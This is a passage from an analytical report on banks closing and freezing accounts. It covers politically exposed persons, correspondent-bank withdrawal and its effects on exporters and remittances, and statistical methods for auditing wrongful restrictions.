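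Real suspicion is the hardest explanation for a closure to assess from outside, because suspicious activity reports (SARs) are confidential. The public can't tell a closure that follows a well-founded report from one that follows a mistake. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in early 2025 that he had seen no evidence of banks dropping customers over politics. He said people had more directly raised the concern that banks were cutting back on clients who posed a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. Even if he was right about the banks' motives, his remarks don't establish how often the clients deserved to be dropped.

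### Britain's figures

Britain has better data on how many accounts banks close, but not much better information on why. Figures released in 2023 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, show that banks closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016/17 and about 343,000 in 2021/22. They don't show whether the number rose because banks had become more suspicious, faced more fraud or reported more fully.

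Figures that Parliament's Treasury Committee obtained in 2024 show that eight banks had closed about 140,000 business accounts in a year, 2.7 per cent of the total. Closure is therefore a real risk for a small firm but far from common, and some of these firms had presumably stopped trading or using the account.

The FCA also asked 34 banks, building societies and payment firms why they had closed accounts in the year to June 2023. No firm reported closing an account primarily because of the customer's political views. The FCA cautioned that it needed to check the firms' own answers.

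The inquiry followed a dispute between the politician Nigel Farage and Coutts, a private bank. Farage used data protection law to obtain the bank's internal papers, which most customers never see. A committee had discussed the commercial value of the account and his public views. A law firm hired by the bank's parent company later found that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, but criticised how the bank had treated him. A form that allows only one "primary" reason would record this closure as commercial and omit the committee's discussion of his views.

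### Relatives and associates of politicians

British anti-money-laundering law requires banks to make extra checks on politically exposed persons, such as ministers, members of parliament and senior judges, because they could be bribed. Banks must also make extra checks on some people purely because of their association with a politically exposed person. These are "family members", including partners, parents, children and the children's partners, and "known close associates", such as someone who jointly owns a company with that person.

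Extra checks on politicians' relatives have a sensible purpose, since a corrupt minister might well hide a bribe in a daughter's account. They are also far more restrained than the tracing systems in India and Thailand. The category extends only one step from the politician, so it doesn't include the daughter's business partner. Banks are expected to scrutinise these relatives, but not to refuse them accounts. When a politician leaves office, the checks on relatives can end at once, while the checks on the politician continue for at least a year. Since January 2024, banks have also had to start by assuming that British politicians and their relatives are less risky than foreign ones.

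The FCA reviewed how firms apply these rules and reported in July 2024 that most did not subject politicians and their relatives to excessive checks, and that none had a policy of refusing them an account because of their status. But some firms used a wider definition than the law does, and some were slow to reclassify people after they or their relative had left office, which kept people under suspicion for links the law does not count.

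This is reassuring about policy, but a bank that doesn't refuse politicians' relatives may still close their accounts for other reasons that result from the family connection. For example, a politician's sister may get repeated requests for documents, miss one and lose her account for failing to reply. The bank would record the reason as a failure to provide information. To detect such cases, the regulator would need to compare closure rates for relatives with those for similar customers who have no politician in the family.

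Banks usually find relatives by matching customers against commercial databases that researchers compile, so errors come more from outdated entries and mistaken names than from machine-learning models.

### Surveys of charities and Muslim customers

Surveys can reach people who never complain. In 2017, the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents charities working in difficult places, published a survey of 305 US nonprofits that work abroad. About two-thirds reported some difficulty with their banks. The most common problem was delayed transfers, at 37 per cent, while only 6 per cent reported an account closure.

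Closures are therefore a small part of these charities' trouble. A delayed payment for fuel or medicine can do serious harm without appearing in closure figures. The survey didn't compare charities with ordinary businesses sending money to the same countries, so it can't show whether banks treat charities worse than other customers. It also relied on answers from the charities, which rarely know the bank's reasons. An essay in New Lines Magazine argues that aid organisations have lost accounts without explanation for years, often after the United States sanctioned individuals in a foreign government, and that banks have dropped customers simply because they were born in Russia. The essay describes how such closures happen but gives no figures for how common they are.

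The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, a US research organisation that studies American Muslims, ran the best-known survey of religious groups. It found that roughly 27 per cent of Muslims had faced problems with a bank, compared with about 12 per cent of the general public. Anthony cites research showing the same gap, more than two to one, and suggests that geography may matter more than faith. One survey found that Muslims' problems came disproportionately from international transactions, sending money and flagged keywords.

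Some invented numbers show that this is possible. Suppose half of Muslims and a tenth of the general public send money abroad. Suppose also that 45 per cent of people who do so run into trouble, whatever their religion, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else. Then:

Muslims: 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 8% = 26.5%

general public: 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 8% = 11.7%

These results almost match the survey, though the bank treats two people with the same payments alike, whatever their religion. But the burden on Muslims would be just as heavy, and a bank could reduce it by treating small family remittances as less suspicious. In the terms Multerer and colleagues used for their simulated accounts, this would be an indirect effect.

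Geography probably explains only part of the gap. Keyword filters can flag a common Muslim name or an Arabic word in a payment reference, which is a direct effect of who the customer is. The survey also covered problems of every kind, from delays to closures, so the gap for closures alone could be larger or smaller. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare Muslims and non-Muslims who send similar sums to the same countries.

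Guilt by network association may also contribute, as in the earlier example of a small community whose members lend each other money. The surveys included no questions about this, and most respondents could not have answered them, because they would not know which of their contacts their bank suspected.

### Two individual cases

Kyle Horn owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 inside, and that 18 months later he was still trying to get the money back. Horn says the closure almost ruined the business. He is suing for the money and for protections for other customers.

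Place's summary of Horn's case mentions no link to a suspect and no learned model. On that evidence, the case shows a very long freeze but can't count as an example of guilt by association. A thief might have bought gold from Horn with stolen money, which would put Horn in Daniel's position. But gold dealers also worry banks because their goods are valuable, portable and easy to resell, and a large or unusual payment could have triggered a fixed rule.

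The evidence of a link is better in the case of Finsbury Park Mosque in London. In 2014, HSBC told the mosque that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite" and closed its account. The mosque had been notorious a decade earlier, when the extremist preacher Abu Hamza controlled it, but new trustees had taken over in 2005. It later emerged that World-Check, a database that many banks use to screen customers, had placed the mosque in its terrorism category. World-Check's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages.

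The mosque's trustees had taken over its building and name, and the database entry linked them to their predecessors' record. Human researchers wrote the entry, so the failure was in record-keeping, not machine learning. Even in this case, HSBC never confirmed that it had relied on the entry, though the mosque believed it had.

### What closure records leave out

Establishing whether a link caused a closure requires knowing which alert started the review and whether the bank would have made the same decision without the link. Customers don't have this information, so their complaints can't provide it. The OCC had access to thousands of internal documents, but its review focused on politics and lawful industries. JPMorgan's altered records on the conservative retailer show that even a bank's own file may not contain the real reason for a closure.

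Statistics could help where individual files don't. Suppose 10 per cent of a bank's customers have received money from a suspected mule, but they make up 30 per cent of those whose accounts it closes. They would be almost four times as likely as other customers to lose their accounts. This would not prove that the link was responsible, because they might also handle more cash or have newer accounts. But if the gap remained among customers with similar histories, the link would be the most likely explanation. Comparing the gap before and after the bank introduced a learned model could suggest whether the model had widened it.

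No regulator has published figures on how many closed accounts belonged to customers who had merely dealt with a suspect. The CFPB was looking into the extent of debanking when Trump took office in January 2025, according to ProPublica. *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (Ni, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors sought account closure data from banks in June 2026. Their inquiry is part of a campaign about political bias, so they have no particular reason to ask which customers lost accounts because of such dealings.

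## What happens when banks cut off other banks

When large banks ended their relationships with smaller foreign banks, they also cut off those banks' customers, whom they had never met. Some towns lost a link to the international payment system while similar towns kept theirs, and economists have compared the two, which closure records don't allow for individual customers. This is close to a natural experiment, an event that affects some people and spares others for reasons that have little to do with them. People at the large banks made these decisions on grounds of policy and cost, mostly without AI, so the results don't measure any model's error rate. They do show how far harm spreads beyond the party that a bank considers risky.

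### How one bank carries another's payments

Suppose a furniture maker in Croatia sells tables to a shop in Chicago, and the two firms' banks hold no accounts with each other. The Croatian bank keeps a deposit at a large bank in New York, which receives the shop's payment and adds it to that deposit. The Croatian bank then pays the furniture maker. The New York bank is called the correspondent, and the Croatian bank is called the respondent.

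Correspondent banks also handle letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter who proves that the goods are on their way. Without one, a small firm may not dare to ship to a buyer it doesn't know. The business is very concentrated, and *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which five banks held 92 per cent of all American trade finance claims.

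Suppose a launderer also has an account at the Croatian bank. That makes the bank a first-degree contact of the launderer, and every other customer, including the furniture maker, a second-degree contact. If the New York bank ends its relationship with the Croatian bank because of the launderer, all of these customers lose their route to American buyers at once.

### The customer's customer

The New York bank can examine the Croatian bank's owners, controls and record. It knows far less about the furniture maker and the launderer, whom it sees only as names on payments. Correspondent banks have therefore worried that regulators expect them to know their customers' customers.

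The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, has said at least twice that a correspondent bank need not check its respondent bank's customers. It said so in June 2015, while stating that the correspondent must check the respondent itself, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In later guidance, it wrote that there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" to check those customers, as Money Laundering Bulletin's *FATF sets out steps to correspondent banking compliance* reports. The guidance also treats de-risking as inconsistent with FATF's recommendations.

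A correspondent bank is not expected to know the customers of its respondent banks, but it must still monitor the payments it carries for them. When a payment looks odd, the correspondent can ask the respondent to explain it. If the explanation is poor, the correspondent has to make a decision about the customer behind the payment.

FATF's statements also did not reduce the fines. In June 2014, American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion, and the previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012. Suppose a correspondent earns $50,000 a year from a small respondent and expects a $100 million penalty if the respondent turns out to be laundering money. Ending the relationship then saves money, by the formula in the first section, once the probability of guilt is above about 0.05 per cent, or one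 in 2,000.

A correspondent bank may cut off a respondent without suspecting it of anything. If proper checks on the respondent cost $60,000 a year, the correspondent loses money on the relationship even if everyone is honest.

Borchert and colleagues asked 91 local banks in 28 economies why correspondents had withdrawn. The most common answer, given by 37 per cent, was that the business was too small to justify the extra checks. Another 32 per cent blamed stricter enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules, and only 3 per cent blamed weaker customer demand. These banks had reason to give such answers rather than admit that their own controls were poor, but a Financial Stability Board survey cited in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found similar reasons. About a third of banks had left relationships that had become unprofitable, because of the cost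 of checks or for other economic reasons, while 22 per cent of correspondents had ended some over concerns about compliance and reputation.

### Exporters in four countries

The best evidence on what happens next comes from Borchert and colleagues' main study, which covers Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. The researchers counted a firm as affected if at least one bank branch in its town belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent, whether or not the firm used that bank. They paired each affected exporter with an unaffected one in the same country and industry, with similar exports, assets and productivity. The matched sample had 23,751 exporters in 706 towns and cities. They then estimated

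effect = change among affected firms − change among similar unaffected firms

| Outcome, compared with similar firms | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exporting | 3.8 points lower | 35.2 points lower after four years |
| Export revenue | No clear difference | 53.2% lower after two years |
| Number of employees | 3.3% lower within a year | 11.8% lower after four years |

If 80 out of every 100 unaffected firms were still exporting after four years, only about 45 out of 100 affected firms would be. The revenue figure includes firms that stopped exporting. Affected firms eventually sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the loss.

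A second comparison used each firm's main bank instead of its town. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a column by two of the researchers, gives the later estimates. Firms whose bank had lost a correspondent were 5.2 percentage points less likely to export in the short term and 19.8 points less likely after four years, when their export revenue was 57 per cent lower.

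Firms seem to suffer less when their own bank loses a correspondent (19.8 points) than when any bank in their town does (35.2 points), which is the opposite of what one would expect. This may be because the records of main banks mostly cover larger firms, which may cope better, and because few unaffected firms remain for comparison after four years. Both figures are large, but the long-run effect is much less certain than the immediate one.

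Smaller and younger firms suffered most because they found it hardest to switch banks. So did firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with, since losing one of two is much worse than losing one of 20. In the version of the study forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that some firms closed.

The harm also reached towns where no bank had lost a correspondent. Firms there became slightly less likely to export as more of their industry elsewhere in the country was affected. The researchers suggest that some foreign buyers moved all their orders to another country. But these firms' export revenue rose slightly, so some of them probably picked up business that affected firms had lost.

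### War, sanctions and falling trade

Banks may leave a place because its trade is already shrinking, so the fall in exports could be causing the withdrawal rather than resulting from it. Comparing firms within one country and industry removes much of this problem. A currency crisis in Turkey, for example, hits exporters whether or not banks have left their town.

Borchert and colleagues also checked whether the two groups were already diverging before the withdrawals. They found no difference with their main method. With a second method, they found that affected firms had been doing slightly better, which can't explain why they later did worse. The towns that lost correspondents did not differ systematically from the others in night-time light (a rough measure of economic activity), the productivity of their firms or the finances of their banks. The researchers also adjusted for local lending,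 so that they would not mistake a shortage of credit for a shortage of payment services. Exporting fell more in towns that lost more relationships per branch.

The main weakness is that the data on lost correspondents comes from only 23 banks. If a few of them were badly run, their customers might have suffered anyway. The adjustments for bank finances help but wouldn't capture, for example, a scandal that scared off foreign buyers.

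The researchers then compared international trade in 17 emerging European markets in the year before and the year after the BNP Paribas fine. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, in countries that had lost many correspondents (19 per cent on average) than in countries that had lost few (7 per cent).

The timing is awkward, because Russia's first invasion of Ukraine, the sanctions that followed and a sharp rise in the dollar all fell in roughly the same period. To deal with this, the researchers:

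- left out trade with Russia and Ukraine
- allowed for each industry's likely exposure to the dollar
- compared sales to the same trading partner in the same year, so that a slump in Germany, for instance, would affect both groups

The results hardly changed. The researchers still regard this test as weaker than the one on individual firms, because the same event can drive correspondent banks away and damage the economy directly. In Moldova, one of the 17 countries, about $1 billion disappeared from three banks in 2014. The loss gave correspondents good reason to leave, and it would have hurt the economy even if they had stayed. Moldova lost 55 per cent of its correspondents between 2012 and 2018, compared with less than 15 per cent in Croatia and Turkey, according to Trade Finance Global.

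An earlier version of the work, *The fight against financial crime* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2021), found that trade fell more in industries that rely heavily on trade finance, and with more distant partners. A shortage of letters of credit would explain this pattern more readily than a general slump.

### Payments that found another route

Studies of whole countries find milder effects. Using data from SWIFT, the network that carries most messages about cross-border payments, Rice and von Peter found that between 2011 and 2018 the number of active correspondents fell by 20 per cent. The number of country pairs with payments between them fell by only 10 per cent, from 10,800 to 9,800, and the total value of payments rose.

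Most pairs of countries and territories could still send money to each other through intermediaries. Rice and von Peter estimated the possible routes between 214 countries and territories from the deposits banks hold with each other. At least 14 per cent of pairs had a direct link, another 74 per cent could use a third country, and 6 per cent needed two. Eight destinations could not receive money this way, and four Pacific islands could not send it either. Smets (2025) notes in *Cross-border payments* that every bank along the chain repeats the compliance checks, so a possible route may still be slow or expensive.

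Rice and von Peter also tested which countries lost the most correspondents. Repeated FATF listings as high-risk were associated with an extra loss of about 20 percentage points. Corruption was also associated with larger losses, and growth and trade with smaller ones. Years under US sanctions did not have the expected effect, partly because some countries under long-standing sanctions gained correspondents. This analysis compares countries at a single point in time, so it can't separate cause from effect as well as the study of exporters can. It suggests that falling trade accounts for part of the retreat and that banks were not withdrawing at random.

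*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used SWIFT data to study what happens when a country is added to a greylist of places with weak controls. The country received up to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent as many as before. The paper found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. The fall was more likely in payments from other countries with weak controls, which is surprising if the cause was banks' fear of strict regulators at home.

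Some of the trade that disappears may also have been criminal, since launderers often disguise payments with false invoices for goods. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, uses differences in when FATF evaluates countries to estimate the effects of stronger anti-money-laundering policies. These policies reduced trade between countries by 4 per cent, mainly in goods that suit false invoicing. Foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent and detected laundering cases by 37 per cent, but there was no measurable effect on fraud or trafficking. So some of the lost exports that Borchert and colleagues measured could have been fake. The lost jobs are harder to explain that way, because invoicing for fake exports takes very few workers.

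The findings of large effects on firms and small effects on countries can both be right. Rice and von Peter cite a World Bank study of eight emerging economies that found limited impact on the wider economy, because local banks coped with fewer and more expensive correspondents. A country can keep its connection to New York through one big bank while the furniture maker's small bank loses its own. If a larger rival then wins the Chicago order, national exports barely change, but the furniture maker still has to lay people off. The studies also measure different things, since being greylisted doesn't always lead correspondents to leave.

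### Somali money transmitters

In May 2013, Barclays told about 250 money transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money from Britain to Somalia. Barclays argued that some money transfer firms lacked proper checks against crime, but it did not publicly accuse Dahabshiil of breaking the law. The money went to families who had no dealings with Barclays, in a country where remittances made up more than 25 per cent of GDP, according to a 2015 estimate that Rice and von Peter cite.

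Dahabshiil went to court, and in November 2013 the High Court in London ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. A settlement in 2014 extended the service to the end of September that year. This gave the firm about 16 months from the first warning to find other arrangements, far longer than most customers get.

Money kept reaching Somalia, but there are few good figures on how fees and flows changed. Banks withdrew gradually, so there is no clear date for a before-and-after comparison, and informal transfers leave few records. In the United States, some transmitters that had lost their accounts sent cash abroad by courier. This kept remittances moving but made them riskier and harder for the police to trace, although anti-money-laundering rules are meant to make transfers safer and easier to trace.

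Rice and von Peter found little evidence across countries that the loss of correspondent banks had raised remittance prices. Fees fell in most countries, although they tended to fall less where more correspondents had left, and every country where fees rose had lost some correspondents. Sending $200 still cost an average of $13, or 6.5 per cent, in early 2025, according to Smets. Stebunovs (2025) found in *Clean Money, High Costs?* that the risk of money laundering adds more to the cost of cross-border payments in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. This fits the idea that banks charge for the risk of being penalised as well as the risk of laundering itself.

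### The trend since 2022

The number of correspondent banking relationships worldwide fell by about a quarter between 2011 and 2022. The decline slowed in 2024 and 2025, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*, but fewer large banks now handle a growing volume of payments. A single bank's decision to leave can therefore cut off more people than it once did.

The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* calls the number of correspondents in its region "unsustainably low" and names seasonal workers and small businesses among those at risk. The Forum runs a project to keep correspondent links open, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but Rice and von Peter report four Pacific islands with no way to send money, which suggests that the concern is real.

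The recent losses of correspondent banks in Central Asia are harder to attribute. In *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite*, Global Trade Review quotes an official at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) who says sanctions on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine have worsened the long decline. He describes some of the region's smaller countries as almost unbankable in dollars. If a country loses all its relevant correspondents, he adds, even the EBRD cannot send dollar loans to the companies that need them.

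## How to measure the harm of wrongful restrictions

The studies of correspondent banking compared exporters that lost a banking connection with similar exporters that kept theirs. Researchers could study people with frozen accounts in much the same way, but they would first have to decide what to count.

### What to count

The basic measure is the wrongful share, the proportion of restricted people who took no part in the offence. A bank should report it separately for each number of steps from the suspect. Suppose a bank restricts 900 people one step away, 450 of them innocent, and 100 people two steps away, 95 of them innocent. The overall wrongful share is about 55 per cent, but the share at two steps is 95 per cent.

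A restriction is wrongful here if the customer is innocent, even if the bank acted reasonably, as with a one-day hold on Maria's $5,500. Anyone auditing restrictions therefore has to ask both whether the customer took part and whether the restriction was reasonable on the evidence at the time.

It also helps to know how many restrictions depended on a link. Multerer and colleagues define a "flip rate" as the share of a model's predictions that change when researchers alter one fact about the customer, such as country. A bank could similarly remove the links from customers' data, as the alert-review system described earlier does in individual cases, and count how many restrictions disappear. All of them would disappear under a pure tracing rule, but with a learned model the share could be anything, and it would directly measure guilt by network association.

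Three more quantities describe how badly a restriction affects someone. The table shows them for Maria, supposing her bank freezes her whole $40,000 balance for 14 days.

| Quantity | Calculation | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Time without access | Days from the start of the restriction until she can use all her undisputed money | 14 days |
| Excess money held | Money held ÷ money disputed | $40,000 ÷ $5,500 = 7.3 |
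| Later losses | What happened to her − what would have happened without the restriction | Unpaid wages, a lost supplier |

The average length of a restriction can be misleading. If nine people wait one day and a tenth waits 131, the average is 14 days, although nobody waited close to that long. Banks should also count restrictions still in force, because a figure based only on released accounts leaves out the people who have waited longest.

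One of the few official figures on how long restrictions last comes from CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings. From at least 2011 until October 2016, the bank typically froze a customer's entire account, and any other accounts the customer had, if it believed that a deposit was fraudulent. Customers were without their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank's suspicion rested largely on an automated filter that flagged accounts for employees to review, and CFPB called this filter faulty. More than a million customers were affected, but the order gives no count of how many deposits were really fraudulent, so the share of freezes that were wrongful can't be calculated from it.

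The amount of money held can be hard to record. The Phuket News reports that banks in Thailand were sometimes supposed to hold more money than an account contained, so customers saw negative figures. A bank that recorded only the sum requested would overstate the amount it held.

Later losses, such as missed rent, lost trade and refusals by other banks, are the hardest to measure, but regulators have accepted that they count as harm. In July 2022, a large American bank settled allegations that an inaccurate fraud filter had frozen people's unemployment benefits. According to JD Supra, the bank had to pay restitution as well as consequential damages, which compensate people for losses that followed from the freeze.

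### Why successful appeals mislead

Officials often defend freezes by citing how few appeals succeed. During the Thai freezes of September 2025, over 1,300 people asked a government centre to release their accounts, according to Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Only 300 supplied the necessary information, and officials cleared about 10 per cent of those, or 30 people. The ministry responsible then put the share of legitimate complaints at 2.3 per cent, Thai Examiner reports. That is 30 divided by 1,300, which counts the 1,000 people whose cases nobody had reviewed as if they were all guilty.

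If there were exactly 1,300 applicants and every review was correct, the wrongful share among them lies between two limits:

lowest = cleared ÷ applicants = 30 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 2 per cent

highest = (cleared + not reviewed) ÷ applicants = (30 + 1,000) ÷ 1,300 ≈ 79 per cent

The true figure may well be in the lower half of this range. The centre asked for little more than a name, an identity card number and account details, and a money mule has more reason than a stallholder to withhold these. But this is a guess about motives, and some honest people may have given up or gone elsewhere. Pattaya Mail's *Thai police handle over 600 bank account unlock requests in two days* reports that police stations received over 600 requests on 17 and 18 September.

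The reviews may also have been wrong. In a separate check of just over 100 cases, banks released 11 accounts. Officials explained that most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail, but an honest trader can have such a link too.

The limits on the wrongful share become almost useless once people who never applied are counted. Banks had suspended about 10,000 accounts in the week. Officials had found 30 applicants innocent and 270 guilty. If the suspended accounts included those of all 1,300 applicants, the wrongful share of the 10,000 could be anything from 0.3 to 97 per cent.

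American health insurance shows how far appeal figures can be from the true error rate, because investigators have also reviewed a random sample of decisions. Medicare Advantage plans are private, publicly funded insurance plans, mainly for older people, that often require approval before treatment. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, estimated how many refusals broke Medicare's coverage rules. The table compares this estimate with two figures based on appeals.

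| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals reversed on appeal, as a share of all refusals, 2018 | 6% |
| Wrongful refusals in a random sample, June 2019 | 13% |
| Appeals that succeeded, 2014–16 | 75% |

The years differ, and the last figure, from an earlier report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, also covers refusals to pay for treatment already given. Even so, someone with only the appeal data could have estimated the wrongful share at either 6 or 75 per cent, and both estimates would have been badly wrong. The random sample also showed that after three months the insurers had reversed only about one in five wrongful refusals (343 of an estimated 1,631 from one week).

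More recent figures have the same problem. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of refusals to fund a stay in a skilled nursing facility, and 95 per cent of those appeals succeeded. By the method used for Thailand, the wrongful share lies between 17 and 99 per cent. The result of an appeal also depends on who hears it. Appeals against refusals of inpatient rehabilitation succeeded between 14 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the insurer, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

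### Reviewing a random sample

An independent body could instead investigate a random sample of restrictions, whether or not the customers had complained. The health investigators did this with 247 refused requests for advance approval. Specialists in the coverage rules checked every file, and doctors read the medical records when the refusal was based on medical need.

When the first doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the refusal counted as wrong, but cases where the first doctor sided with the insurer usually went no further. The panel could therefore correct a doctor who wrongly found against the insurer, but usually not one who wrongly sided with it, so the 13 per cent figure may be slightly too low. To avoid this bias, a bank audit should send a sample of both kinds of verdict to a second reviewer. Neither reviewer should know whether the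 customer appealed.

Such audits can also be routine. The United States has audited refusals of unemployment benefit since 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state samples 150 cases a year for each of three types of refusal. Investigators seek new information from claimants, employers and others, and complete about 98 per cent of the cases. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of refusals over ten years were improper. State rates can differ widely from the national average. In 2023, 11 per cent of refusals based on insufficient past earnings were improper nationally, compared with 26 per cent in California and 35 per cent in Georgia.

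California's results also show why auditors should separate procedural errors from wrong outcomes. Over 97 per cent of its refusals on earnings contained some error, although about three-quarters of the refusals were right. A bank might likewise send the wrong notice to someone who really is a money mule.

Auditing bank restrictions would be harder, because a claimant's past earnings are usually on record somewhere and an account holder's guilt often isn't. Reviewers should be free to answer "can't tell", and the audit should report a range to allow for those cases. If they find 77 wrongful restrictions in 385 cases and can't decide another 40, the wrongful share of the sample is between 20 and about 30 per cent.

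The number of cases needed is modest. For a 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *n* is the number of cases, *p* is the expected wrongful share and *d* is the acceptable margin of error. If nobody knows what to expect, the safe choice for *p* is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points:

*n* = 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 385

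To get this precision separately for people one step, two steps and three or more steps from a suspect, the audit needs 385 cases from each group, or 1,155 in all. At four hours a case, the review would take about three people a year. If the bank had restricted only 500 people in one group, a correction for small populations would reduce that group's sample to 218.

Smaller samples can detect only large problems. In an example report for an imaginary state, the U.S. Department of Labor estimates an improper share of 11.6 per cent from 128 completed cases, plus or minus about six points. That is precise enough to distinguish the state from Georgia but not from a state with a rate of 15 per cent.

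Because the audit takes equal samples from groups of unequal size, it must weight the results. Suppose the bank restricted 6,000 people at one step, 3,000 at two and 1,000 further away, and the audit finds wrongful shares of 40, 80 and 90 per cent. The overall share is

0.6 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 90% = 57 per cent

A simple average of the three would give 70 per cent.

### Working out what the restriction caused

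Researchers can review a random sample of restrictions to estimate how many innocent people were affected, but this doesn't establish what the restrictions did to them. Some customers who miss their rent after a freeze would have missed it anyway, so researchers need to compare restricted customers with similar people whose accounts stayed open.

One source of such people is a cut-off. If a bank restricts everyone with a risk score of 80 or more, customers who score 79 and 80 should be almost the same in every other way. Any sudden jump in missed rent at 80 is then probably due to the restriction. Staff sometimes override the score, and the calculation can allow for this. Suppose the bank restricts 70 per cent of people just above the line and 10 per cent of those just below it, and missed rent is three percentage points higher above the line. The effect of a restriction is

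3 ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 5 percentage points

This applies only to people near the line, and it fails if staff quietly adjust scores to get the result they want.

A police programme in Chicago shows how easily the design can fail. In 2013, the police listed 426 people they thought were at high risk of being involved in shootings. A statistical formula with only two inputs scored people by their links to murder victims. People had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with someone who was later killed, and a second-degree link if police had arrested them together with someone who had a first-degree link. The police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone with the maximum score.

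*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, used matching instead of comparing people on either side of these cut-offs, because headquarters staff used their own judgement about whom to list and many unlisted people had scores as high as listed people's. The researchers took 17,754 unlisted people with at least one link to a murder victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests and links. The weighted group provided about as much information as 273 people, and the researchers adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score.

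Being on the list made no clear difference to whether someone was shot or killed, but listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and its reported uncertainty ranges from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. The researchers also tested five outcomes, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

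The likely explanation is that police used the list to look for suspects. Officers told the researchers that they did this after shootings, although the formula predicted homicide victims, not killers. The list may therefore have changed whom the police arrested without changing who fired a gun. Freezing accounts could have a similar effect. If a bank investigates frozen customers more closely, it will file more suspicious activity reports about them and could mistake those reports for proof that the freezes were right. An evaluation therefore needs evidence gathered in the same way about restricted and unrestricted people.

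The evaluation also shows why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. After the list began, Chicago had about four fewer murders a month than expected from the long-term trend. But the researchers found drops at least as large when they pretended that the list had started in one of the six previous months, because the improvement had begun before the list existed.

A bank can measure the harm its restrictions cause by introducing a new link-based rule in stages. It could start the rule in half its regions in January and the rest in July, choosing at random which regions go first. Until July, it would record whom the rule would have restricted in the remaining regions, without restricting them. If 12 per cent of the restricted people miss their rent, compared with 7 per cent of those who were only recorded, the effect is five percentage points. The study would need about 540 people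 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

Payments between regions can make the study underestimate the harm. If a freeze in a January region stops Maria from paying a supplier in a July region, the supplier may miss the rent as well, so the comparison group is harmed too. Assigning whole communities of closely connected accounts to the same start date would reduce this error.

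The bank can't follow a customer after closing the account, so measuring later losses requires other records. A national statistics office could link restrictions to tax, credit and court data and publish only totals. It could then compare earnings, loan refusals and evictions between restricted and unrestricted customers over several years, and check whether the two groups were already diverging before the restriction, as the study of exporters did. Reporting results by type of customer would show whether the harm falls mainly on people such as temporary residents.

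### Setting a threshold from the costs

With estimates of harm, a bank or regulator can work out how strong the evidence should be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that an account holder is guilty, *C*1 the cost of a wrongful restriction and *C*2 the cost of missing an offender. By the same reasoning as in the first section, but counting everyone's losses instead of only the bank's, restriction is the cheaper choice when

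*p* > *C*1 ÷ (*C*1 + *C*2)

If a wrongful restriction costs $5,000 and a missed offender costs $20,000, the threshold for restricting an account is a 20 per cent probability that it belongs to an offender: $5,000 ÷ ($5,000 + $20,000). Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts that each have a 17 per cent probability of belonging to an offender. On average, freezing them all would prevent losses of $3.4 million from 170 offenders but cost 830 innocent people $4.15 million.

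The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of harm. Counting only the bank's lost profit of $200 gave a threshold of about 1 per cent. Wells Fargo paid over $160 million to more than a million customers, or roughly $160 each. If that were the full cost of a freeze, the threshold would be 0.8 per cent. But compensation may be much smaller than the harm, especially for someone who lost a tenancy.

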